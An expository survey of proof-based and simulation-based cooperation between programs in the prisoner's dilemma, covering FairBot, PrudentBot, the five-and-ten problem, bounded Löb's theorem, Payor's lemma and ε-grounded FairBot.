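Barasz and colleagues prove that no formula can fix this without referring to how the opponent acts toward another agent, as PrudentBot somewhat clumsily does with DefectBot. If X has rank 0 and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot. To see why, suppose PA proves X(FairBot). By D1, it also proves □X(FairBot), which is the condition for FairBot to cooperate with X. So PA proves that FairBot cooperates with X, just as it proves that CooperateBot does, and a rank-0 formula gives the same result for both.

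PrudentBot isn't the best possible modal agent, and it's unclear what "best" could mean. TrollBot cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against PrudentBot. For any two modal agents that act differently against some modal agent, there is a third that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. *Robust Cooperation* also gives a less artificial example, WaitFairBot(K), which cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates with it. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot(K) once K is large enough.

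The level method shows why. WaitFairBot(K) defects at every level up to K, so up to that level it behaves like DefectBot. If the opponent defects against DefectBot from level n upward and K is at least n, it also defects against WaitFairBot(K) at level K. PA+K then can't prove that the opponent cooperates, so WaitFairBot(K) defects at all higher levels too. A modal agent can look only a fixed number of levels ahead, and there is always a fair-minded opponent that waits longer than that before it can cooperate.

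### When PA is too weak and PA+1 is not

PrudentBot's second condition needs the extra axiom in PA+1. A variant that conducts both searches in PA would, like the original, defect against DefectBot from level 1 upward but not at level 0, so PA can't prove that it defects against DefectBot. When two copies of the variant meet, neither finds the proof that its second condition requires, so both defect. The variant defects against FairBot for the same reason.

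Löb's theorem makes mutual cooperation provable, but its special case, the second incompleteness theorem, makes most defections unprovable in PA. Proving that a program like FairBot defects means proving that its proof search fails. That requires proving the system it searches in is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything. A program can therefore verify in PA that its opponent will cooperate because of a proof, but it needs PA+1 or a stronger system to verify that its opponent will defect for lack of one.

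PA+1 is not always strong enough for PrudentBot's second condition. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 instead of PA cooperates with DefectBot at levels 0 and 1 and defects only from level 2 upward, so PA+1 can't prove that it defects. PrudentBot therefore defects against this FairBot, which defects in return, although an ordinary FairBot would have cooperated with either of them. Letting PrudentBot use PA+2 or something higher for its second condition fixes this. Barasz and colleagues observe that this change lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents without making it exploitable, since its first condition alone prevents exploitation. However, the WaitFairBot example shows that no fixed n makes PA+n sufficient for every reasonable opponent.

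### The five-and-ten problem

Patrick LaVictoire, quoted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), says so many MIRI papers cite Löb's theorem because it illustrates the self-reference involved when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. FairBot does this when it reasons about an opponent that is reasoning about FairBot. An agent that uses proofs to compare its own options does it too, even with no other agent present, and Löb's theorem can then lead it to a bad decision.

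*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, describes an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The agent knows its own source code and that of its universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes. It looks for a proof that taking the $5 leads to x dollars and taking the $10 leads to y dollars, with x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the $5, though we would expect it to find none.

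The reason is that in ordinary logic "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. Let p be the sentence "the agent takes the $5", and consider the claim

"if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0."

The first half is obvious. The second half can be true only if the agent doesn't take the $10, so PA proves the whole claim equivalent to p. (The other combinations with x greater than y are contradictory, so PA could prove them only if it were inconsistent.) The agent takes the $5 exactly when PA proves this claim, which gives

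p ↔ □p.

This is the equation for FairBot against itself. Its only solution is that p is provable, so the agent takes the $5. The agent acts on a *spurious* proof. The proof is valid, but "if it takes the $10 it gets $0" is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. Thinking longer wouldn't help, because the equation has no other solution. Having only one solution helps FairBot because its designer wanted the provable action, but it hurts this agent, whose designer wanted it to take the $10.

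The example is somewhat contrived, since the agent treats the $5 differently from the $10. If it instead looked for any proofs about both actions and took the better action, the result would depend on the order of its search. Checking short proofs first would give the right answer in a universe this simple. In a universe that is harder to predict, the genuine proof is longer, but the spurious proof can stay short because it doesn't depend on the added complications.

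Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* shows that even an agent that only checks proofs is vulnerable. UDT, or updateless decision theory, chooses among policies by what would follow from the agent's having each one. In Slepnev's example, the world pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else, and the agent takes an action if it is given a valid proof that the action is best. The proofs come from a program that searches for a proof of the sentence X, "action 1 yields 5, and any other action yields at most 5". If X has a proof, the program will find it and the agent will take action 1, which makes X true. PA can formalize this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves X, and the agent gets 5. Slepnev concludes that an agent can't rely on just any source of valid mathematical arguments, because valid arguments can make it choose arbitrary actions.

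Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair, which researchers call "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing its options, the agent checks for each action whether PA proves that the agent won't take it. If PA does, the agent takes that action at once, which would make the proven statement false. Since PA is sound, no such proof exists. This blocks spurious proofs, which start from a proof that the agent won't take some action.

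We can check the rule on the five-and-ten problem with the level method, supposing the agent checks the $5 first. At level 0 PA proves everything, including that the agent won't take the $5, so the agent takes the $5. At level 1 PA no longer proves that, but it does prove that the agent won't take the $10, so the agent takes the $10. From level 2 upward PA proves neither, so the agent compares its options. Since "the agent takes the $5" is true at level 0 and "the agent takes the $10" is true at level 1, PA can't prove a false payoff for either option just because the agent never takes it. The only payoffs PA can prove are the real ones, so the agent takes the $10.

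The agent deliberately keeps PA from proving what it will do, although PA+1 can prove that it takes the $10. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, finds this unappealing and adds that it's unclear whether an agent able to edit its own code would keep the clause. But he proves that, for one class of agents, only this clause or something with the same effect guarantees the best result. These agents have finitely many actions, know in what order they test possible payoffs, and can ask an oracle what is provable. Their payoff depends only on their action. Their choice depends only on the true payoff of each action and the first payoff they test for it. The only order that guarantees the best result starts, for every action, at or above the highest possible payoff. This has the same effect as playing chicken, because a proof that the agent won't take some action would immediately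 make that action look as good as possible.

The agent can also avoid the problem by not comparing actions. Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* considers an agent that takes an action only after proving that if it takes the action, it will achieve some fixed goal, such as getting at least $7. Since the agent then takes the action, the "if" part is true and the agent achieves the goal. The problem returns when the agent tries to improve on a fallback option. If the fallback is the $10, the agent can prove that taking the $10 leads to $1 and take the $5 instead, which makes the statement about the $10 vacuously true.

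Adding uncertainty does not reliably help either. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that is confident it always takes the left path, except in the unlikely event that a cosmic ray damages its circuits. Going right is now possible, so the agent can consider what would happen if it did. But it would go right only if it were malfunctioning, which would have many bad consequences, so it concludes that going left is better. If that is why it always goes left, its reasoning has gone wrong in the same way as before. A more promising remedy is to make the agent take each action with some small probability, so that it can learn what each action does over many similar games.

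The five-and-ten problem can also arise without Löb's theorem. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the same failure in agents whose beliefs are prices set by traders. A rich trader can make one action look bad by betting on what would happen if the agent took it. If the agent then avoids that action, the bets are called off, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. Since this involves no proofs or provability predicate, a better proof system can't solve the problem in general. Part of the difficulty is saying what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

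## Keeping proof-based cooperation when proofs are short or beliefs uncertain

FairBot's unbounded proof search can't run on a real computer. DupocBot(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", follows the same rule but checks only proofs of at most k characters. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) also study CupodBot(k), which cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects.

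The limit on proof length matters even in simple matches. CupodBot(10) cooperates with DefectBot because ten characters are too few to prove that DefectBot defects, while CupodBot(10⁹) finds a proof and defects.

When DupocBot(k) plays a copy of itself, both copies cooperate if k is large enough. This outcome is harder to predict, because the program seems to need a proof that it finds a proof that it finds a proof, and so on, which would not fit within any character limit. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members, about 95% guessed that the search would fail and the program would defect.

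### Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length

The usual proof of Löb's theorem goes from "B has a proof" to "it is provable that B has a proof" without tracking proof length. When length matters, this step has to allow for a longer proof. Showing inside a formal system that a proof of ℓ characters is valid requires going through its steps, which generally takes more than ℓ characters.

The sentence □_k φ means that φ has a proof of at most k characters. If we put the same limit k on every box in the proof of Löb's theorem, the argument fails. It turns a k-character proof of the auxiliary sentence B into a proof of A with more than k characters, but the hypothesis is now □_k A → A, which we can apply only when A has a proof of at most k characters.

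Critch (2016) repaired the argument with two changes. He gave the auxiliary sentence a much smaller limit than k, which leaves room for proofs about its proofs. He also proved the result for all large k at once. Such a proof has a fixed length, and to apply it to a particular k one only has to add the digits of k a few times. The version in Critch and colleagues covers any proof system S that extends PA and meets four efficiency assumptions:

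- S can express every computable function.
- S can write the number k in about log k characters.
- Proofs in S can introduce abbreviations and use them from then on.
- There is a constant e* such that, for any proof of ℓ characters, S can verify that proof in at most e*ℓ characters.

Let p[k] be a statement about the number k. The theorem, called the parametric bounded Löb theorem, states that if S proves

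□_k p[k] → p[k] for all k above some threshold,

then S proves p[k] for all k above some threshold, possibly a higher one. The limit in the box can also be a computable increasing function f(k) instead of k, as long as f(k) grows faster than log k. A slower function would make the hypothesis empty, because a proof of p[k] has to be long enough to contain the digits of k.

The proof follows the usual one but also keeps track of proof lengths. Let g be a limit that grows faster than log k but much more slowly than k, such as (log k)².

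1. By a version of the diagonal lemma for formulas with a parameter, there is a formula ψ[k] such that S proves ψ[k] ↔ (□_g ψ[k] → p[k]) for all k.
2. Suppose ψ[k] has a proof of at most g characters. S can verify that proof in e*g characters, which proves □_g ψ[k]. Combining the two proofs with line 1 gives a proof of p[k] whose length is a multiple of g, and for large k this is less than k. So □_g ψ[k] → □_k p[k].
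3. By the hypothesis of the theorem, □_k p[k] → p[k]. Hence □_g ψ[k] → p[k].
4. By line 1, ψ[k] holds. S has now proved this for all large k in one proof of fixed length.
5. Applying that proof to a particular k adds only a multiple of log k characters, so for large k the result fits within g. S can verify this too, which gives □_g ψ[k].
6. Lines 3 and 5 give p[k].

To apply the theorem to self-play, let p[k] be "DupocBot(k) cooperates with a copy of itself". If p[k] has a proof of at most k characters, DupocBot(k) finds it and cooperates, so S proves □_k p[k] → p[k]. By the theorem, S proves p[k] for all large k. For large enough k, the proof also fits within k characters, so both copies find it and cooperate. The regress does not arise because ψ[k] refers to its own provability instead of nesting endlessly.

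By the same argument, two copies of CupodBot(k) defect against each other when k is large, as their unbounded versions do. This is also surprising, because CupodBot looks nicer than DupocBot. CupodBot never defects against a program that cooperates with it, whereas DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Checking all strings in alphabetical order takes time exponential in k. But the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, and two DupocBots that happened to check the right proof first would cooperate almost at once. Critch and colleagues conjecture that a version with a good search strategy could run on an ordinary computer.

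Self-fulfilling proofs can also defeat a program's purpose, as in the five-and-ten problem. Critch and colleagues proposed DIMCID(k), which defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and expected it to cooperate with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against every opponent once k is large enough. Any proof that DIMCID defects also proves the conditional, because a conditional with a false premise is true. So a short enough proof that DIMCID defects would make it defect, and by bounded Löb such a proof exists whatever the opponent does.

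### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot(k) defects against CupodBot(k) while CupodBot(k) cooperates, but they couldn't prove it. The programs differ only in that C and D trade places, which suggests that they take opposite actions. DupocBot is unexploitable, so it would have to be the one that defects. This symmetry argument isn't a proof, because C and D don't trade places inside the proof checker. If the proof system represents C by 0 and D by 1, for example, a proof about cooperation and the corresponding proof about defection may have different lengths, so only one might fit within k characters.

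In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem for a proof system in which the symmetry is exact. Their system S is PA with two extra constants, c_C and c_D, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Swapping c_C and c_D throughout a proof leaves the axioms of PA unchanged and turns the new axiom into its swapped version, which is also an axiom of S. The result is therefore a valid proof of exactly the same length, measured in symbols.

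Formal systems usually refer to a program by its code number, and exchanging the constants c_C and c_D wouldn't change that number. Duclaux and colleagues therefore construct each program's name from these constants so that the exchange turns "DupocBot(k)" into "CupodBot(k)" and vice versa.

It follows that swapping C and D throughout both players' source code, including in the sentences they try to prove, reverses both of their actions. When DupocBot(k) plays CupodBot(k), the swap turns each player into the other, so their actions must be opposite. Since DupocBot is unexploitable, it defects and CupodBot cooperates. This holds for every k because the argument does not require estimating the length of a proof.

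The level method shows that the unbounded versions of the programs behave the same way. At level 0 every boxed sentence is true, so FairBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. At every higher level, FairBot cannot have a proof that CupodBot cooperates, because CupodBot defected at level 0, so FairBot defects. CupodBot cannot have a proof that FairBot defects, because FairBot cooperated at level 0, so CupodBot cooperates.

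The transposition argument depends on how S treats the two actions, so it doesn't settle the match for every proof system that Critch and colleagues allow. Still, a designer would probably have no reason to want the outcome to depend on which action has the shorter name.

Duclaux and colleagues formalised their results in Lean, a proof assistant whose small core program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. The formalisation has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. The researchers designed the definitions and statements, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code in about two months. To check what the theorems mean, a reader needs to study only ten definitions, besides the mathematical logic library they build on.

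About 96,000 of the lines replace the last of Critch's four assumptions, that S can verify a proof of ℓ characters in at most e*ℓ characters. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound for their S, a degree-16 polynomial in ℓ. Bounded Löb still holds because its proof only requires S to verify proofs whose length is about a power of log k, and any power of log k is eventually smaller than k.

The required k can be very large, however. With g = (log₂ k)², a polynomial of degree 16 allows (log₂ k)³² symbols for the verification. Even if we ignore all constants, this stays below k only when k is greater than 2²⁵⁶. The shortest proof that two DupocBots cooperate may be far shorter than this estimate suggests, but the theorem gives no practical value of k at which cooperation starts.

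### Short proofs that a search fails

The formalisation covers twelve programs and determines the outcome of 69 of the 78 possible matches, including each program against itself. In the other nine, a program needs a short proof that some other search fails, and nobody knows whether such a proof exists.

For example, CupodTrollBot(k) searches for a proof that its opponent's source code is exactly that of CupodBot(k). It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot(k) there is no such proof, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. But it cooperates only because its search fails, so to cooperate, DupocBot has to prove, in at most k symbols, that a search through all proofs of up to k symbols finds nothing. Both programs cooperate if it can prove this; otherwise DupocBot defects against an opponent that cooperates.

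S can prove that any particular failed search fails, since there are only finitely many proofs to check, but for some searches this proof has to be longer than k. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a length-limited version of Gödel's argument. AntiBot(k) searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and S would have proved something false. So the search fails and AntiBot(k) defects, but no proof of at most k symbols shows that it defects.

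The argument doesn't decide the match with DupocBot because, unlike AntiBot, CupodTrollBot doesn't search for a proof about itself. To relate that match to consistency, let Con_S(n) be the sentence that no proof in S of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. As with unbounded searches, proving that a search fails also proves that S is consistent, but here only up to about the length searched. More precisely, if DupocBot(k) finds the proof it needs, then S can prove Con_S(n) in only about (log k)² symbols more than k, where n is only about log k less than k.

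Friedman and Pudlák showed that a proof of Con_S(n) needs at least n^ε symbols for some ε > 0. Duclaux and colleagues know of no result that decides whether about n symbols are enough, a question they call the bounded consistency problem. In their tables they assume that no proof within the limit shows that the search failed, but none of their theorems depends on this assumption.

The problem also affects PrudentBot, because one of its two conditions for cooperating is a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues constructed a version that uses the same limit k for both proof searches. If S has no short enough proofs of failure, this PrudentBot defects against itself and against DupocBot(k) for all large k. If S has them, it cooperates with both.

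The unbounded PrudentBot avoids the difficulty by using PA+1 for its second search. When proof lengths are limited, the remedy would be a larger limit instead of a stronger system.

### Payor's lemma

The proof of Löb's theorem is hard to follow because its auxiliary sentence has no obvious meaning for the agents. Critch and colleagues conjectured that a proof that refers to itself, beginning "this proof is a proof of C", could avoid this sentence. Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) changes the hypothesis instead. It uses a lemma by James Payor, which says that if a system proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x. The lemma's full proof follows, using the same rules D1 and D2 as the proof of Löb's theorem.

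1. x → (□x → x), a tautology.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by D1.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

The proof doesn't use D3, the rule □x → □□x (also called internal necessitation). Kumar (2023) points out in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* that it therefore holds in K, the weakest normal modal logic. It also doesn't use the diagonal lemma. Critch counts about 6 lines of logic for this proof, compared with about 18 for proving Löb's theorem.

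Payor's lemma needs fewer rules because it assumes more. Its hypothesis implies line 4, which is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem. The proof of Löb's theorem starts from line 4 alone, so it has to construct a self-referring sentence. In Payor's lemma, x already has the required structure. An agent whose action satisfies □(□x → x) → x must still be able to refer to its own code, so the fixed point is now in the agent's definition instead of the proof.

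A comment on Critch's post uses possible worlds to show why the lemma is true. Here □x means that x is true in every world visible from the current one. Suppose x is false in some world u. By the hypothesis, □(□x → x) is also false in u, so there is a world v visible from u where □x is true but x is false. Since x is false in v, the same reasoning gives a world w visible from v where x is false. But □x is true in v, so x must be true in w, which is a contradiction. This proof needs only two steps from u, whereas the corresponding proof of Löb's theorem also needs the condition that there are no infinite chains of visible worlds.

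### Cooperation in a group

Suppose agents A, B and C each use a proof system that extends PA. Let E be the statement that all three cooperate, and let □_E X mean that all three systems prove X. Each agent follows the rule of cooperating if its own system proves □_E E → E. For A, this means □_A(□_E E → E) → A, and likewise for the others. Combining the three rules gives

□_E(□_E E → E) → E.

The combined box □_E satisfies D1 and D2 because each of the three boxes does. So Payor's lemma applies with x = E, and all three agents cooperate.

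Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, reads □_E E → E as "the group is trustworthy", meaning only that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it does. Each member joins after verifying that the group is trustworthy. Each agent could instead look for a proof that the others cooperate, which would also work, but the proof would involve A's reasoning about B's reasoning about C's reasoning.

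For two players, the corresponding program cooperates exactly when it proves "if my cooperation is provable, my opponent cooperates". If A says that the program cooperates and B says that its opponent does, then A ↔ □(□A → B). The comments on Critch's post contain a proof that A implies □B. D3 gives A → □A, because if the program has found the proof it needs, it is provable that it has found it and therefore that it cooperates. Applying D3 again gives □□A, and combining this with □(□A → B) gives □B. If the system is sound, the program therefore cooperates only with opponents that cooperate. Conversely, □B implies □(□A → B), so the program cooperates whenever its opponent's cooperation is provable.

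So A ↔ □B, which is FairBot's definition. In PA, Payor's lemma gives a shorter proof of cooperation but not a new kind of cooperator. The proof that the program is unexploitable still uses D3, although the proof of cooperation does not.

The "if" in these rules could let an agent prove □_E E → E simply by proving that E has no proof. In PA this can't happen, because by the second incompleteness theorem a consistent system never proves that a sentence has no proof in that system. But a system can prove that a sentence has no proof of at most k characters, so an agent with a limited proof search could cooperate for the wrong reason.

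A comment on the post proposes a remedy for two players. The agent cooperates if, for some i up to its limit, it finds a proof of length i that "if my cooperation has a proof of length i + c, my opponent cooperates". The constant c is large enough that finding this proof guarantees that a proof of the agent's cooperation of length i + c exists, so the "if" part is true whenever the agent cooperates. The comment claims, without proving it, that such programs cooperate with each other when their limits are large enough. Critch expected Payor's lemma itself to have a version with short, medium and long proofs in the appropriate places, but he hadn't yet worked out the exact lengths. So the parametric bounded Löb theorem is the result for limited searches that has a full proof.

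### Why Löb's theorem fails for uncertain beliefs

Proof-based cooperation extends easily to programs that act randomly but are still certain of what they have proved. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DupocBot that cooperates with probability q if it proves that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and otherwise defects. For large k, the probability that two copies both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, or at least q² if their random choices are independent.

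The internal form of Löb's theorem, □(□x → x) → □x, can fail if □x means "the agent's probability for x is above 0.9". Suppose the agent gives x a probability of 0.01 and knows that it does. Then it knows that □x is false, so it is certain of □x → x, even though it does not believe x. This can't happen when □ means provability in PA, because PA can't prove that a sentence is unprovable.

The proof of Löb's theorem fails at D2. If the agent gives both x and x → y a probability of 0.91, the probability of y may be as low as 0.82, which is below the threshold. Each further use of the rule can lower the probability again. This failure helps an agent that wants to trust its own judgement, but it removes the usual argument for cooperation.

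Abram Demski's *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) observes that Payor's lemma can do without D2. It uses the rule only in line 2, where x → (□x → x) is a theorem and not merely a likely statement. If x → y is a theorem, y is at least as probable as x, so a probability above the threshold for x gives one above the threshold for y. This weaker rule is enough for the rest of the proof to go through unchanged. Besides ordinary logic, Demski makes two assumptions about the probability function P, which the system can itself reason about:

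- If the system proves x, it proves P(x) = 1.
- If the system proves x → y, it proves P(x) ≤ P(y).

It isn't clear that these assumptions are consistent with the rest of probability theory. They are consistent on their own, because a function that gives every sentence probability 1 satisfies both, but that function is useless. Demski would also want the other usual laws to hold, such as contradictions having probability 0. The system would then know the laws that its own probabilities obey, and a sentence about its own probability, such as a probabilistic liar sentence, might lead to a contradiction. Paul Christiano and others had constructed consistent probabilities that are accurate about their own values, but their paper didn't show that the system could also know the laws.

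Kumar argued that the lemma holds in Christiano's logic, assuming that a sentence has probability 1 exactly when the system proves it. Demski replied in a comment that this assumption is false, and gave as a counterexample the sentence L, "the probability of L is less than 1". If L had a probability below 1, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact, which is L itself. L must therefore have probability 1, which makes it false, so a sound system can't prove it. Kumar later added a note that the post's framing is "somewhat confused" and that readers should not take it literally, but stood by some of its core intuitions.

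If some version of the lemma holds, group members could require different degrees of confidence. In Kumar's version, A, B and C have thresholds a, b and c, and e is the highest of the three. Each cooperates if its probability for "if the group's cooperation has probability above e, the group cooperates" exceeds its own threshold. A probability above e exceeds all three thresholds, so the three rules combine as before and the lemma implies that the group cooperates.

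A comment on Kumar's post extends this to unreliable agents. If each of the three cooperates with probability above 0.9 when its condition holds, all three cooperate with probability above 0.7. Demski noted that this shows only that the agents should expect cooperation. Their expectation is evidence of actual cooperation only if their probabilities are reasonably accurate.

Preventing exploitation is a separate problem, because the proof for the two-player program used D2 and D3. Suppose an agent cooperates exactly when it is confident that "if I am confident that I will cooperate, my opponent cooperates", and it knows that its opponent is DefectBot. The quoted statement is then equivalent to "I am not confident that I will cooperate". An agent that knows its own probabilities therefore cooperates with DefectBot if it expects to defect, and defects if it expects to cooperate. This is the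 "do the opposite" equation again, and the agent's forecast of its own action is wrong unless its probability of cooperating is exactly at the threshold.

### Demski's comparison of the two results

Demski's *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) calls □x *belief*, □x → x *reliability* and □(□x → x) *trust*. By Löb's theorem, trust in x is enough for belief in x. By Payor's lemma, x is believed if trust in x provably makes x true. An agent can use Löb's theorem by making some desirable x true whenever x is provable, or Payor's lemma by making x true whenever trust in x is provable.

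The property called "reliability" is not always desirable. A comment on Demski's post points out that if x is bad, an agent that expects x should resist it, not bring it about because of that expectation. For example, two copies of CupodBot both defect because each can prove that the other will.

Löb's theorem suggests a general decision procedure. For each action, the agent looks for the best x such that taking the action would make □x → x true, then takes the action with the best result. Demski considers this procedure fragile because it is sensitive to the strength of the players' proof systems. An agent that is almost certain both PA and PA+1 are sound shouldn't care much which of them it uses, yet the choice can determine whether two programs cooperate.

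He would like a procedure based on Payor's lemma that also works with probabilities. Critch's group strategy doesn't qualify, because it is a fixed rule for a game in which someone has already defined what counts as cooperating. The natural analogue would look for the best x such that taking the action makes □(□x → x) → x true. For provability, this is closely related to the procedure based on Löb's theorem, because □(□x → x) and □x are equivalent. But that equivalence follows from Löb's theorem, so it fails for probabilities.

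Demski has not found a decision procedure for the probabilistic case and isn't sure that this is the right analogue to look for. He doubts that it generalises Critch's strategy, and doesn't see how any procedure could unless someone told the agent which other agents exist.

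## Predicting another program by running it

The most direct way to predict what a program will do is to run it. This works on any code, whereas a proof search works only on code one can prove things about. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

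Let CopyBot be the program that runs its opponent against CopyBot and then makes the same move as the opponent. It cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. When it plays itself, it never moves, because the first copy runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end.

If x and y are the moves of the two copies, the code gives x = y and y = x. As with the "copy" equation, the least fixed point leaves both at ⊥, although (C, C) and (D, D) are solutions too.

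In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) studied strategies whose conditions refer directly to the players' actions. They call an outcome coherent if each player's action is the one its strategy prescribes, given what all the players do. Two players who copy each other have two coherent outcomes, (C, C) and (D, D). Some combinations of strategies have no coherent outcome, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete in general.

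In a coherent outcome, two players' actions may justify each other in a circle. The least fixed point excludes this, because every move in it must trace back to a move that depends on nothing. Van der Hoek and colleagues proved that if no decision depends on itself, even indirectly, there is exactly one coherent outcome. Iterating from ⊥ reaches this outcome by working out the decisions that depend on nothing, then those that depend only on these, and so on.

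FairBot also matches its opponent's cooperation, but when it plays itself, the only solution to its equation, p ↔ □p, is cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues note that a successful simulation is a proof of how the simulated program behaves. CopyBot can use only proofs of this kind, and none exist when it plays itself. FairBot also searches for proofs that reason about a program without running it, including the one Löb's theorem provides.

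CopyBot would be good enough if the players submitted their programs in turn. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld explains that a player who submits CopyBot first gives the other player a reason to submit a program that cooperates. CopyBot fails only when both players submit it.

### Cooperating outright with a small probability

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved the problem by giving the program a small chance of moving without running its opponent. His ε-grounded FairBot has two rules:

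- With probability ε, cooperate.
- Otherwise, run the opponent against this program and make the same move.

Suppose ε = 0.1 and two copies meet. Let p be the probability that a copy cooperates. With probability 0.1 it cooperates outright, and with probability 0.9 it copies a program that cooperates with probability p. So

p = 0.1 + 0.9p,

and the only solution is p = 1. Iterating from 0 gives 0.1, 0.19, 0.271 and, after n steps, 1 − 0.9ⁿ. This is the probability that the copy makes its move using at most n nested programs, including itself. It is about 65% for n = 10 and 99% for n = 44. Banach's theorem also applies, since each step multiplies distances by 0.9.

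When ε = 0 the program is CopyBot again, and the equation becomes p = p, which every p satisfies. Any positive ε makes both copies cooperate with probability 1, but the program takes longer to run when ε is smaller. Each player's run uses 1/ε nested programs on average, so there are about 10 per player, or 20 in the whole match, when ε = 0.1, and ten times as many when ε = 0.01. Filan objected that this is wasteful, because the length of FairBot's proof doesn't depend on any such parameter. Oesterheld agreed, but suggested that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and choose the depth at random in one step, instead of making the nested calls.

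A larger ε makes the program easier to exploit. For ε = 0.1, it cooperates with DefectBot 10% of the time. With the payoffs used earlier (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 and 0 otherwise), DefectBot averages 1.2 points and the ε-grounded program 0.9. DefectBot would still have done better by cooperating, which earns 2. In general, an opponent that cooperates with probability q gets

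1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q

points on average. When ε is below 1/2 this is highest at q = 1, so two copies are a program equilibrium. The exact limit depends on the payoffs. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, gives it as 2/3 for a game in which mutual cooperation pays 3 and defecting against a cooperator pays 4.

The table shows how the program does against several opponents when ε = 0.1.

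| Opponent | Equation for p | p | Probability that the opponent cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | p = 0.1 + 0.9p | 1 | 1 |
| CooperateBot | p = 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DefectBot | p = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| A program that runs its opponent and does the opposite | p = 0.1 + 0.9(1 − p) | 0.526 | 0.474 |
| A program that defects outright with probability 0.1 and otherwise copies | p = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9p | 0.526 | 0.474 |

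Against the program that does the opposite, the ε-grounded program cooperates with probability p = 1/(2 − ε). The innermost program always cooperates, and each level at which the opponent runs reverses the move passed up to it. The ε-grounded program therefore cooperates when the number of reversals is even. For ε = 0.1, the probability of this is 0.1 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.1/0.19, or about 0.526.

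If both players use the version that defects outright, the equation becomes p = 0.9p, whose only solution is p = 0, so both always defect. The outcome depends entirely on the outright move, just as FairBot's outcome against itself depends on which action it takes when it finds a proof.

Oesterheld proved that the ε-grounded program and FairBot cooperate with each other. If PA proves that the ε-grounded program cooperates, FairBot cooperates. The ε-grounded program then cooperates whether or not it runs FairBot. This argument can be carried out in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the ε-grounded program cooperates, and FairBot finds the proof. PrudentBot needs a small change, because it requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and the ε-grounded program occasionally cooperates with DefectBot. The two cooperate if PrudentBot only requires a proof that its opponent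 defects with at least a certain probability, set no higher than 1 − ε.

Like FairBot, the ε-grounded program cooperates with CooperateBot, though it would earn an extra point by defecting. Oesterheld told Filan that it isn't obvious how bad this is. The other player might pick at random from a series of programs, where the first is CooperateBot and each later one cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with the program before it. Defecting against CooperateBot would then lose the cooperation of the second program. But Oesterheld thought that in real tournaments, where many entries are just badly written, players should mostly try to exploit programs that always cooperate.

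The ε-grounded program resembles tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The innermost program's move corresponds to the first round, and the move of each program around it corresponds to the next round. Oesterheld turned other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs in the same way, and proved that the programs inherit properties of the strategies. With this construction, a strategy can respond only to the opponent's last move, so a strategy such as "cooperate until the opponent defects" needs more than one simulation.

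### Running several opponents at once

With three players, the natural extension is to cooperate outright with probability ε and otherwise run both opponents. Let h be the probability that such a program halts when all three players use it. It halts if it moves outright or if both simulations halt, so

h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

This equation has two solutions, 1 and ε/(1 − ε). Iterating from 0 gives the smaller one. For ε = 0.1, the sequence begins 0.1, 0.109, 0.1107 and converges to 1/9, so the program runs forever with probability 8/9. Each program starts 1.8 new ones on average, so programs start faster than they finish. An analyst who only checked that h = 1 solves the equation would wrongly conclude that the program always halts.

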